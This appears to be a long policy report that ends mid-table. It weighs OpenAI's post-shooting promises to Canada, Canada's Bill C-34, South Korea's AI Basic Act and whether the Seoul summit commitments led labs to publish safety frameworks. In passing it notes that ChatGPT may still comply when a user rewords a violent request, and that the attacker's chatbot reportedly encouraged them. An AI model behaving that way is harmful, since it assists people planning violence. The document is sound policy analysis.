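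If OpenAI relaxed its criteria in the second half of 2025, it did so after banning the account but before the attack. Rechecking recent bans under the new criteria might then have flagged the account while there was still time to call the police. The letter does not mention any such check, and OpenAI seems not to have made one, or at least has never claimed to. The retroactive review matters because other banned accounts could also meet the new criteria.

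However, "several months" could mean any time from the autumn to the turn of the year. O'Leary also credits "continued learnings" for the conclusion about the June account, so part of the change may have come after the shooting.

| Subject | In place before the meetings, according to OpenAI | Promised in February or March 2026 | Public evidence by early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
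| Rules for telling the police | More flexible criteria; experts advise on hard cases | Strengthen the criteria further with Canada; be open about referrals | OpenAI says its rules are stronger; no published criteria or Canadian figures known | O’Leary |
| Contact with the RCMP | No direct contact described | Set up direct contacts | No public confirmation that they are working | O’Leary |
| Banned users who return | A detection system, which missed the second account | Improve detection; check automated thresholds periodically | OpenAI says it has improved detection; no outside check known | Vennavally-Rao |
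| Local crisis help | Referral of users to support such as helplines | Match the help to the user's country or region | No public account of what changed in Canada | O’Leary |
| Past cases | No review described | Apply the new standard to cases already flagged | No result published, and OpenAI did not specifically confirm the promise | BetaKit |
| Report on new systems | – | Give the government a report | Unclear whether it arrived; the institute received "protocols" | Global News |
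| Canadian experts | – | Assess how to include them in reviews | No known outcome | Global News |

### What OpenAI delivered

Most of the promises had no deadline, which makes it hard to call any of them broken. The letter described them as "immediate steps", so the lack of public evidence after nine months is a reason to doubt that OpenAI carried them out. It doesn't prove that nothing happened, because OpenAI could have set up a telephone line to the RCMP in March without announcing it.

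The best-supported claim is that OpenAI improved its detection of repeat offenders. The company had said so by September, but it has not said by how much, or how many returning users it has since caught. Follman also asked whether OpenAI's systems had ever flagged the attacker's second account and, if so, what the company did about it. He told CTV News that OpenAI had declined to answer any of his questions. Without an answer, nobody outside the company can tell whether it needed to fix a system that failed to connect the two accounts or its own failure to act after the second one was flagged.

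OpenAI has done less well at keeping its promise of openness about referrals. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company refused the province's request for the attacker's chat records. OpenAI may have had legal reasons for refusing. By then it faced dozens of claims in California from victims and their families, and it was asking the court there to dismiss them, arguing that the cases belonged in British Columbia. The litigation gave it an obvious incentive to say as little as possible, which would explain its silence about the attacker's conversations. That is a weaker excuse for not telling Canadians how many users it has referred to the police since March, because the number would identify nobody.

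When British Columbia sued, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company "remains committed to working collaboratively with government and law enforcement officials". The spokesperson did not report progress on any particular promise in the statement Weichel quotes.

In March, British Columbia's chief coroner announced an inquest that will consider the role of AI and may bring out some of the missing facts. Sharma said she hoped OpenAI would take part.

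### The Canadian AI Safety Institute's review

Solomon asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to check OpenAI's answers. On 10 April he said that the institute now had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report. He promised, "We will get accountability" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). Neither the report nor a summary is known to have been published by early December. Solomon had originally asked for technical advice to his office, so the institute may have finished its work and given it to him privately.

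It is also uncertain what the institute was examining. After the March call, the government said it would study the company's "model". BetaKit understood that it would study OpenAI's report on high-risk offenders and repeat violators. By April, the subject of the examination was the protocols.

Testing the model could show the institute whether ChatGPT still complies when a user rewords a violent request. Reading the protocols would show it what reviewers are supposed to do. The institute would need a sample of flagged accounts, including ones OpenAI decided not to refer, to learn what reviewers actually do. There is no public sign that it has seen any. The June 2025 decision was a judgement about one account, so someone could have read and approved the written rules without learning of it.

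Even so, the Canadian institute has, at least on paper, looked at how a company decides when to call the police. Britain's AISI tests models and their safeguards, but its arrangements with the labs do not obviously provide that kind of access. The Canadian institute got access because a minister demanded it after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and no published agreement gives it a continuing right to that access.

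### Whether the changes apply outside Canada

OpenAI appears to apply the broader changes everywhere. O'Leary describes one referral protocol and one system for detecting repeat offenders, and limits neither to Canadian users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, describes how the company trains ChatGPT to distinguish fictional or historical discussion of violence from conversations moving towards a threat, and it doesn't limit this training to one country either.

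OpenAI also refers users to the police outside Canada. It reported a Florida man to the FBI after he described a detailed plan to murder his former girlfriend, and police arrested him, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). The case is little help in judging whether the new criteria made a difference, because a detailed plan against a named person might well have met the old test. A referral in which the user had left out the target, the means or the timing would be better evidence of change.

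The promises specific to Canada are smaller: the police contacts, the possible role for Canadian experts, and further adjustment of the referral criteria to "the Canadian context". The promise of local crisis help is only partly specific to Canada, because OpenAI said it would match that help to each user's country or region, which should benefit people elsewhere too.

None of this binds other companies. Solomon said in February that he would meet other AI developers to seek a consistent approach, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are not known to have made comparable promises. A Canadian who switched from ChatGPT to a competitor's chatbot would be subject to whatever referral rule that competitor had chosen.

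### Bill C-34

In June 2026 the government introduced an AI strategy, a privacy bill and an online safety bill within two weeks (Karadeglija (2026), in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). The online safety bill, C-34, covers chatbots. In February ministers had not decided whether such a law should, and in April Solomon still would not say directly. In *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the Government of Canada explains that voluntary action by digital services "has not kept pace" with online harms. Three years earlier, it had been confident in the voluntary code.

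The bill's text, published by the Parliament of Canada, deals with several of the subjects on which OpenAI had made promises:

- **Crisis help.** If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.
- **Telling the police.** A new Digital Safety Commission must issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP.
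- **Openness.** Each company must give the commission its criteria for notifying the police, if it has any, along with the number of notifications and the agencies it contacted. It must also publish a version of this plan, leaving out the circumstances of each notification and anything that could prejudice an investigation.

The bill lists the sections that a chatbot company must comply with to "act responsibly", and the section on police guidelines is not among them. A company that ignored the commission's guidelines and did not tell police about a dangerous user would therefore probably not break the law by that alone. The government could perhaps close this gap later, because the bill lets it make regulations on how chatbots must handle users who express violent intentions. The listed chatbot duties do not mention banned users who return or a review of past cases.

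The crisis measure also depends on the chatbot detecting a user's expressed intention, so it might do little about a user who presents a plan as fiction.

The publication requirement is the more useful part for checking OpenAI's promises. Canadians could use the number of referrals and the criteria behind them to see whether the company had changed its practice and to compare it with other large chatbot companies.

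None of this was in force by December. Committee hearings were due to begin in the week of 16 November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). On 5 December one day of public testimony remained, with amendments to follow in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass. The government must then set how many users a chatbot needs before the law applies to it, and the commission must write its guidelines.

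The committee has given much of its attention to a different part of the bill, a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. But Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the committee.

Sharma welcomed the bill in June but said it fell short of what British Columbia had asked for, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). After the Mother Jones report in September, she asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)). In February, Eby had called for a national threshold above which every AI company must report planned violence, with penalties for those that don't.

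### The privacy objection

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that requiring companies to report chatbot conversations to the police at a lower threshold could harm privacy. He argued that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and he saw no significant difference between an email account and a chatbot.

The technology commentator Amber Mac replied that the comparison fails because developers design chatbots to be agreeable and persuasive. An email service only carries a message, while a chatbot can encourage the person writing it. The reported contents of the second account support her. But her argument supports making the chatbot behave better and does not show that the police should see more conversations.

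A stronger reply to Geist's objection is that OpenAI already monitors conversations. Its software scans them for signs of violence, and its staff read some of those it flags. In June 2025 this intrusion had already happened, and OpenAI only had to decide whether to act on what it had found. The reply works for cases like that one, but it is less convincing as a defence of a legal duty, because a company facing penalties for missing a threat would probably scan more and have its staff read more.

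OpenAI says hundreds of millions of people use its products. If a rule wrongly flagged only one user in 100,000, the company would give police the names of 1,000 harmless people for every 100 million users, including novelists and people in distress. Some might face armed officers at the door. Others might stop telling a chatbot, or anyone else, about violent thoughts they wanted help with.

Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* applies the objection to the bill, arguing that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue will push companies to do more than the law requires. The bill has some protections against this. It does not require companies to search conversations for harmful content, and the commission must consider privacy when it writes guidelines. Because those guidelines seem to carry no penalty, the objection is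 stronger against Eby's proposal than against the bill. Still, a company's lawyers may be as cautious about the guidelines as they are about the rest of the law, where a violation could cost up to 3% of revenue.

The bill's guidelines would also cover any case where there are reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will cause death or serious injury. That is a lower bar than OpenAI's 2025 test, which required credible and imminent planning. The commission could recommend reporting only the more serious of these cases. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* that any law should be narrow enough to protect users' privacy but should still require companies to inform the police when they have deep concerns about safety. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34*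 (2026) lists the protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the constitutional rights the bill engages.

Leaving the matter to companies does not protect privacy either. OpenAI widened its criteria for referring users to the police before any minister asked it to, without a public debate and without publishing the criteria in full. Users therefore cannot tell what might now get them reported, nor can Eby judge whether the new rule would catch the next attacker. Both would need to know how many people OpenAI refers and how many of them the police find to be dangerous. OpenAI could publish the first figure, but the second would have to come largely from the police.

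## South Korea's AI Basic Act: what it requires of foreign frontier companies

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to foreign companies as well as Korean ones. The largest foreign providers must name a representative in Korea. Companies offering generative AI must tell users when a product uses it and label its output. Developers of the models trained with the most computing power must manage those models' risks and report to the government.

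In its first ten months, the law had little visible effect on frontier labs. By August, Anthropic was the only foreign AI company that had finished naming a representative. The government said in January that no model in the world met the conditions that trigger the law's safety duties, and no company is known to have filed a safety report since.

### How far the Act reaches

Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A company therefore cannot escape by keeping its servers and offices elsewhere, as the lawyer Lee Su-kyung (2026) explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*

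The Act gives little detail. The most exact rules tend to come from the documents below it, which are a presidential decree, ministry notices and guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, according to Baker Botts, an American law firm. Eichen's article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the fullest English account of the duties but does not separate binding rules from advice.

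The Act also distinguishes developers, which build and provide AI, from operators, which use a developer's AI to offer a product. OpenAI is both when it runs ChatGPT. If a Korean shop builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model, the shop is the operator and has some of the duties that OpenAI would otherwise have.

### Safety duties for the largest models (Article 32)

Early summaries of the law, including Cooley's, gave a single test for "high-performance" AI: at least 10^26 operations in training. The final decree has three conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

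- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations in total to train it.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- It could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights.

The first condition concerns the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training. Some English summaries, including Eichen's, give it as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed. The government revised the decree in July 2026, but MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) describes changes to procurement and support for start-ups, not to these conditions. Kim Dong-won's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026) reports that the conditions were still the same in November.

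A developer whose system meets all three must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. According to Eichen, the developer updates its risk assessments every quarter, and the people who make them must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. The developer also reassesses each risk after reducing it, to check that the measure worked.

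Incidents include loss of control over a system, leaks of personal data and physical harm from its output. After learning of an incident, the developer has 24 hours to tell the ministry, seven days to send a first report on its response and 15 days to report how it resolved the problem. The developer must also submit documents on its risk management and incident response within three months of determining that the system meets the conditions. If a later change increases the risk, the developer has a month to submit further documents.

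Much of this overlaps with the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul in 2024. Korea's law is more specific about deadlines and independent staff, but companies report to a ministry rather than to the public. These accounts of Article 32 also mention no level of risk at which a company must stop developing or releasing a model.

### Notices, labels and high-impact uses (Articles 31 and 33–35)

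Under Article 31, an operator must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and label what the AI produces. Neither duty applies where the use of AI is already obvious.

For ordinary text or images, the operator can choose a visible label or an invisible one, such as a watermark or metadata. With an invisible label, it must also tell the user at least once in words. Deepfakes (sounds, images or videos that people could easily mistake for real) need a visible or audible notice. Under the guidelines, an AI-generated video should carry a logo throughout, though the rules for art are less strict. A label in the app is enough for output that stays there, but a downloadable file must carry its own label.

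Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in certain areas. The Act lists ten such areas, including nuclear plants, drinking water, loans and school assessment, and lets the government add others by decree (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). The three articles require risk plans, explanations of results and human oversight.

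The Act's requirements for high-impact AI systems mostly do not apply to frontier labs. Under the guidelines, a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system becomes the developer of that system. A Korean firm that used Anthropic's Claude to screen job applicants would have to meet most of the requirements itself, though it would probably ask Anthropic for documents.

### The domestic representative (Article 36)

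A foreign provider with no address or business office in Korea must name a representative there if it meets any one of these tests:

- It had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year.
- It had revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services in the previous year.
- It had an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

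A fine for disobeying one of the ministry's orders also triggers the duty, whatever the company's size.

A ministry official told Lee Na-yeon (2026, *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*) that the need for a representative depends on who runs the service, so a company with a subsidiary in Seoul may still have to appoint one if its foreign head office runs the service.

The representative submits the safety results required by Article 32, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and helps the company carry out its duties for high-impact systems, including by checking that documents are accurate and current. If the representative breaks the law in doing this work, the Act treats the breach as the company's own. The company must report the representative's name and contact details to the ministry and publish them online.

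### A worked example

Tamarack, an imaginary AI company in Seattle with no Korean office, had revenue of $670 million last year. AI services brought in $500 million of that, but only $3 million came from Korea, where the company averaged 200,000 users a day.

Whether Tamarack meets the first test depends on the exchange rate. The International Trade Administration converts 1 trillion won to $662 million, which would put Tamarack just over the threshold. Cooley converts it to more than $681 million, which would put Tamarack just under. The law uses the previous year's average rate, so a company near the threshold could become subject to the duty, or stop being subject to it, even if its sales don't change.

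Tamarack meets the second test because its AI revenue is roughly 75 times the threshold of ten billion won (about $6.6 million). Neither Lee Su-kyung nor the International Trade Administration describes this test as limited to sales in Korea. If it were, Tamarack's $3 million in Korean sales would fall short. Tamarack fails the third test, with 200,000 daily users, but it must still name a representative because meeting one test is enough.

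The compute test is separate. Tamarack's largest model has 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the company trained it on 40 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb puts the training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 400 billion × 40 trillion = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 4% below the threshold. Tamarack then uses 10^25 more operations to train the model to reason and use tools, which brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26. If the ministry counts this later training, as the decree's word "cumulative" suggests, the model exceeds the threshold.

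Even then, Tamarack has to submit a report only if the model also meets the other two conditions. It could argue that its model is not state of the art because it is a year behind the best ones. If Tamarack accepts that the model qualifies, it has three months to send its documents to the ministry through its representative.

### How the ministry could learn a model's training compute

In practice the ministry would have to rely first on Tamarack, because the company has the records of its training runs and the three-month deadline starts when the company makes its own determination.

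An outsider can try to estimate the total from the hardware. Suppose a journalist learns that Tamarack used 20,000 chips for 150 days, and that each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second. Chips never run at full speed for a whole training run, so the total also depends on the average percentage of that maximum they reached, which only Tamarack knows. At 40%, the total was about 1.04 × 10^26. At 30% it was 7.8 × 10^25, well below the threshold, and at 50% it was 1.3 × 10^26. The number of chips and days could be similarly uncertain.

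The ministry can ask for the figure because it has the power to request data and carry out inspections, according to Eichen, and a company that refuses an inspection can face a fine. But Korean officials cannot inspect a data centre in Washington state, and the ministry has put off nearly all investigations during the law's first year. A company's statements to other governments might help more, because some American rules use the same threshold. If Tamarack had told an American regulator that its model passed 10^26 operations, it could hardly tell the Korean ministry otherwise.

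None of these methods settles the other two conditions, which are whether a technology is state of the art and whether its possible effects are broad and serious. Unlike training compute, which is a number, these are judgements on which a company and a ministry could disagree in good faith.

### Fines, orders and the grace period

South Korea's science ministry told reporters that companies would be fined only if they ignored an order to correct a breach (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). That is the general approach, but *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a guide by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, shows that two of the duties most relevant to foreign labs are exceptions.

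| Duty | Consequence of a breach | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance about AI (Article 31) | A fine of up to 30 million won, with no order needed first | Shin & Kim |
| Label AI output (Article 31) | A corrective order, then a fine if the company ignores it | Shin & Kim |
| Manage and report on the risks of high-performance AI (Article 32) | Not on the list of breaches that lead straight to a fine, so presumably an order first | Cooley |
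| Meet the duties for high-impact AI (Article 34) | A corrective order, then a fine if the company ignores it | Shin & Kim |
| Name a representative (Article 36) | A fine of 20 million won, with no order needed first | Lee Su-kyung |

Unlike many Korean fines, the fine for not naming a representative does not rise with repeated breaches. It is 20 million won, or roughly $14,000, which is about 11 minutes of Tamarack's revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in that much in under two seconds in 2024, based on its reported revenue of about $350 billion for the year.

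A lab has more reason to fear suspension, but suspension would also anger the lab's Korean customers, so the ministry will probably use that power rarely.

The grace period lasts at least until January 2027, and officials said they might extend it. Lawyers disagree about what it covers. Shin & Kim list corrective orders among the measures the ministry has postponed, while Eichen warns that the ministry can still issue them. A ministry official told Son, a reporter for the Korean news site DigitalToday, that the law defers only punishment and that the duties already apply. On that view, a large provider that has not named a representative is already breaking the law.

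### The first ten months

Anthropic named its Korean subsidiary as its representative, with a legal executive at its head office as the responsible person, and published the contact details. Google had applied by 7 August, but the ministry was still waiting for it to complete its filing. OpenAI had not finished the process, and a ministry official had told Son that the requirement applied to OpenAI. Neither Google nor OpenAI is known to have completed the process since.

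The official said companies were still settling how much authority a representative should have. They worried less about the fine than about how following Korean law might affect their contracts and their position under international law. But Lee Na-yeon's industry sources said the companies were already talking to the ministry and saw no urgency. Some may also have been waiting for a bill, introduced in May, that would favour Korean subsidiaries as representatives and require companies to keep a permanent line of contact.

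All of these explanations are probably partly true. The form requires little more than a name and contact details, so the paperwork itself cannot explain a delay of more than six months. But the company is responsible for its representative's breaches, so its lawyers have reason to be careful. The ministry has not made the decision easier, since a public agency only recently commissioned research on what a representative should do. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign providers before the end of the year to ask about the delay and urge them to file.

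No model is known to count as high-performance. In January, according to Jie, the government believed that none did, in Korea or abroad. That is hard to reconcile with what the companies had said. Since July 2025, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as possibly able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, which sounds like a broad and serious risk to life. The government must have thought that the leading models did not meet the compute or technology conditions, or it read the third condition very narrowly. It is not known to have explained which. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several more capable models, so the January view needs checking again.

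If no model qualifies, no company owes a safety report. One could have sent a report privately, but the ministry has announced none.

There is also no good evidence that foreign labs changed their labels because of the Act. A company that already attached invisible marks to its images might have needed to add only one notice, which an outsider could easily miss. Companies were at least trying to work out the rules. The ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by September, including 212 about notices and labels and 117 about high-impact AI, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (Cho, 2026). Some companies complained that invisible watermarks were hardly worth using if they also had to give a notice. A bill in the National Assembly would divide labelling duties between the companies that develop models and those that use them, which could give foreign labs more duties.

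### The other Korean representatives

Korean news outlets correctly reported that OpenAI had named a local representative, but it did so under the country's privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Act. The AI Basic Act has its own representative requirement, so a company can comply with one law and still breach the other. A third such requirement, for online commerce, is forthcoming.

| Law | Regulator | What a covered company must do | Date | Position of the labs | Source |
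|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | Name a representative and report it to the ministry | In force since 22 January 2026; fines deferred | Anthropic finished; Google and OpenAI had not by August | Lee Na-yeon |
| Personal Information Protection Act | Personal Information Protection Commission | Name its Korean subsidiary, if it has one, and say so in its privacy policy | 2 April 2026 | OpenAI updated its policy on 1 April | Son |
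| Consumer protection law for online commerce | Fair Trade Commission | Name a representative for consumer disputes and official inquiries | 21 January 2027 | Applies to Google and OpenAI | Lee Min-hyung |

In September 2025 the privacy commission found that 16 foreign companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, used law firms or other outside companies as their representatives although they had subsidiaries in Korea. It told them to appoint their subsidiaries instead. OpenAI did so a day before the deadline.

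This makes the cautious explanations for OpenAI's delay under the AI Basic Act less convincing. The company had a Korean subsidiary it was willing to name, and it acted when a regulator set a date and was ready to check. The comparison is imperfect because the two representatives have different jobs and OpenAI already had a privacy representative to replace. Still, it suggests that a firm deadline affects the company's behaviour more than the size of the fine does. The Fair Trade Commission's rule will be another test, since companies that miss its deadline may face immediate investigation (Lee Min-hyung, 2026, *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*).

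### Whether the law is too weak to matter

Korean civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" when they saw the draft decree (Lee Sangeun, 2025, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*). The record since then supports much of their criticism. The safety duties apply to no known model, the fines are trivial, and the ministry has promised to delay collecting them.

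A system must meet all three conditions to fall under Article 32, so the article doesn't cover a dangerous model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations. This gap is likely to matter more over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same compute. Baker Botts, summarising the drafts, described a second way to designate a system as high-risk, regardless of its compute, but the accounts of the final decree don't mention it.

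The small safety budget is another weakness. The ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won next year on AI performance and infrastructure but less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) on safety and trust, according to figures obtained by a lawmaker (Park, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). Britain's AISI alone has £66 million a year. If the ministry cannot afford to examine frontier models, it will have to accept companies' reports without checking them.

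The government says it wanted a starting point. "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going," Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, told reporters in January. The Act does provide some foundation. The ministry can end the grace period without new legislation, and the government can lower the compute threshold by amending the decree, though raising the 30 million won ceiling on fines would require amending the Act itself. British ministers would first have to get a law through Parliament. Korea also has a legal right to demand information from a foreign lab, which Britain lacks. But the ministry has suspended that right for a year and considers that no models currently fall within the class it covers. So far, the right has given the ministry no more than AISI gets by asking, and probably less.

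### Whether it burdens companies

Industry made the opposite complaint. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the Act covers ordinary tools, uses blunt measures such as labels and compute thresholds, and makes companies report on their procedures instead of measuring how their systems perform.

The point about procedures is fair, because a lab could update its assessments every quarter, keep its safety team independent and still release a badly protected model. The 24-hour deadline for reporting an incident is also demanding, since a company may not yet understand what happened, though the staggered reports allow for that.

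For a frontier lab, though, the extra work looks small, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already assess severe risks under their own frameworks and could reuse much of the material. The uncertainty is harder on smaller companies and on those that use AI in sensitive areas. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (Kim Dong-won, 2026), the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that assesses loans with AI it built itself. The bank could argue that the law does not apply to it because it provides loans and not AI, even though the system decides whether customers get credit. Kang wanted clearer definitions, which would help both the bank and its customers. The ministry has responded to such worries with the help desk and the grace period, which reduce the risk of a fine but don't tell the bank whether the law covers it.

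### American trade objections

American companies have objected mainly through trade groups. CCIA (2025), which represents technology companies, raised "serious concerns" about the draft decree's rules on transparency, high-impact systems and impact assessments, and asked the ministry for more precise definitions. That December, in *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령(안)에 관한 의견서* (2025), the software industry group BSA told the ministry that its own earlier concerns remained unresolved.

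The representative requirement is the easiest rule to challenge in a trade complaint because it applies only to foreign companies. The revenue tests strengthen the complaint. An American company with 1 trillion won in global revenue and few Korean customers must name a representative, while one with 900,000 daily users in Korea might not have to if its revenue is small. Korea can reply that it can already reach domestic companies at their offices, so the rule puts foreign providers in roughly the same position. Compliance also costs little for companies that have a subsidiary in Korea, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

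The US government is not known to have made a formal trade complaint about the Act. Its International Trade Administration's guidance for exporters is fairly relaxed. It calls the Korean regime "flexible", contrasts it with the more prescriptive European one, and advises companies to prepare Korean-language notices and check their duties before they launch. Washington might object more strongly if the ministry suspended an American service or fined an American lab, but the ministry has so far done neither.

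## How much of this did the governments cause?

The companies did a fair amount of what Britain, South Korea, Japan and Canada asked for, but this doesn't show that the requests caused them to do it. A minister can count a lab's safety framework as a promise kept even if the lab had planned it for a year or wrote it mainly to satisfy EU regulators.

The Seoul commitments prompted at most nine of the 20 signatories to publish a first framework, and the publication dates suggest about six. There is a stronger case that Britain changed testing, because AISI was examining an unreleased model months before its American counterpart is known to have done so. Canada can take credit for a few small promises from OpenAI that no other government had requested.

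### Five tests

Nobody can rerun these three years without the summits, so attribution depends on indirect evidence. Five tests help, though each can mislead.

Timing is the easiest thing to check, because a company can't have acted on a request it had not yet heard. But it may hear of a request long before the public does, because governments usually negotiate such texts with the signatories. A deadline can also get too much credit, since some of the work that arrives just before it may have been nearly finished anyway.

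Comparing signatories with non-signatories does not reliably show what signing changed, because companies choose whether to sign. Those that already do most of what a text requires have the least to lose by signing, so signatories will tend to look better even if the text has no effect.

Companies sometimes give reasons for their policies in their documents. A company that cites a summit probably had it in mind, but thanking a government is easy and may win some goodwill. The wording can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British request of 2023, welcomed Britain's support for such policies and said the company wanted all frontier developers to adopt them. It then said that "this" had motivated Anthropic to publish its own policy, which could refer to the British support or to the company's own wish. The next sentence said Anthropic was adopting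 the policy "unilaterally".

The removal test is to see whether a company continues a practice after the pressure stops. If the practice stops too, the pressure was probably sustaining it. If it continues, the company may have wanted it all along, but it may also have got used to the practice, or another government may have started to demand it.

The last test is to look for rival causes, meaning anyone else who wanted the same thing at the same time. When there are many, each government can look unnecessary, even if the company acted only because several parties asked at once.

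### Safety frameworks: at most nine of 20

METR lists 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them Seoul signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Britain and Korea announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. That leaves:

12 − 3 = 9 companies that first published after the announcement

9 ÷ 20 = 45% of the signatories

Of the 17 signatories that had no framework on the day of the announcement, nine (53%) had published one by December 2025.

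Nine is the most that can be attributed to the Seoul summit, because the count includes every first framework published afterwards. Magic probably published its framework in 2024, but the British government did not list the company as a signatory until February 2025, so Magic may have written its policy before signing. Naver also published in 2024, well ahead of the deadline. As a Korean company, it had an obvious reason to please the summit's co-host, but the date alone doesn't show that this was why it published.

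The evidence is much better for Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon, which all published in roughly the week before the Paris summit, and for xAI, which produced its draft as the summit opened. Nvidia might be a seventh case, since it published at about the same time. A forum post called *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, written about a week before the deadline, predicted that several more companies would publish frameworks within days to appear to meet their commitments. Because this prediction was made in advance and proved correct, it is stronger evidence than an explanation offered afterwards. Even Google, which already had a framework, published an update on 4 February, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025).

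Meta and Amazon also named Seoul in what they published.

The maximum is lower still if we count only documents that contain what the companies promised. METR credits only three of the nine companies, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, with thresholds and both halting conditions. By that standard, Seoul can have prompted at most three of the 20 signatories (15%) to publish a first framework.

### Companies that did not sign

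At first, the comparison with other companies looks very favourable to Seoul. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, lists 16 companies that signed an earlier set of American commitments in 2023 and 2024, ten of which also signed at Seoul. The following comparison combines that list with METR's and adds two Chinese developers from the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index that signed neither set of commitments.

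| | Signed the Seoul commitments | Did not sign them |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the White House commitments | 8 of 10 have a framework | 0 of 6 have one |
| Did not sign the White House commitments | 4 of 10 have a framework | 0 of 2 have one (Alibaba and DeepSeek) |

No company outside the Seoul group has a published framework on METR's list. The six companies in the upper right are Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, and most of them do not try to build the most capable general-purpose models. They had little reason to sign at Seoul or to write a framework, so the gap between the two groups exaggerates the effect of signing.

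Alibaba and DeepSeek are a fairer comparison because they do build such models. They have not published frameworks, but nor have the three Chinese companies that signed, so signing made no visible difference among Chinese developers.

### Google DeepMind's four days

Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement. If the company was responding to the coming summit, governments could have prompted at most ten signatories, or half, to publish frameworks.

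Several signs suggest that Google DeepMind timed its Frontier Safety Framework for the Seoul summit. The company's post of 20 May, *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* (Lue, 2024), said it had introduced the framework to contribute to discussions about shared ways of managing risk. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss it in Seoul the following week. A critical post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, guessed, and made clear it was guessing, that the company had rushed the document out for the summit. It also mentioned hearing that the company's safety team had better and more detailed plans.

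The framework's vocabulary is partly British. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) said that the framework followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", the term British ministers had used in their guide before the Bletchley Park summit. The plan was also to have the framework fully in place by early 2025, when the Paris summit took place, though the timing may be a coincidence.

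However, Google could not have done the underlying research in a few weeks. Its safety team had already built tests for dangerous capabilities, tried them on Google's best models and published a paper on them. Its two main competitors had also adopted frameworks months earlier. The summit probably determined the week of publication, but Google would probably have published a similar framework in 2024 without it.

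This case also shows that the calculation covers only Seoul. Of the 12 frameworks, only Anthropic's is older than the Bletchley Park summit, so earlier British pressure could also have contributed to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. Britain has the weakest claim to have influenced Anthropic's, because the company had announced in March 2023, before Britain announced any summit, that it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if they met safety standards.

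### Where the Seoul text came from

The labs also influenced the governments. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, published a design for what it called a responsible scaling policy. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five components, and all five reappear in the British guide a month later and in the Seoul commitments the following May.

| Component | METR, September 2023 | UK government, October 2023 | Seoul commitments (AGORA), May 2024 |
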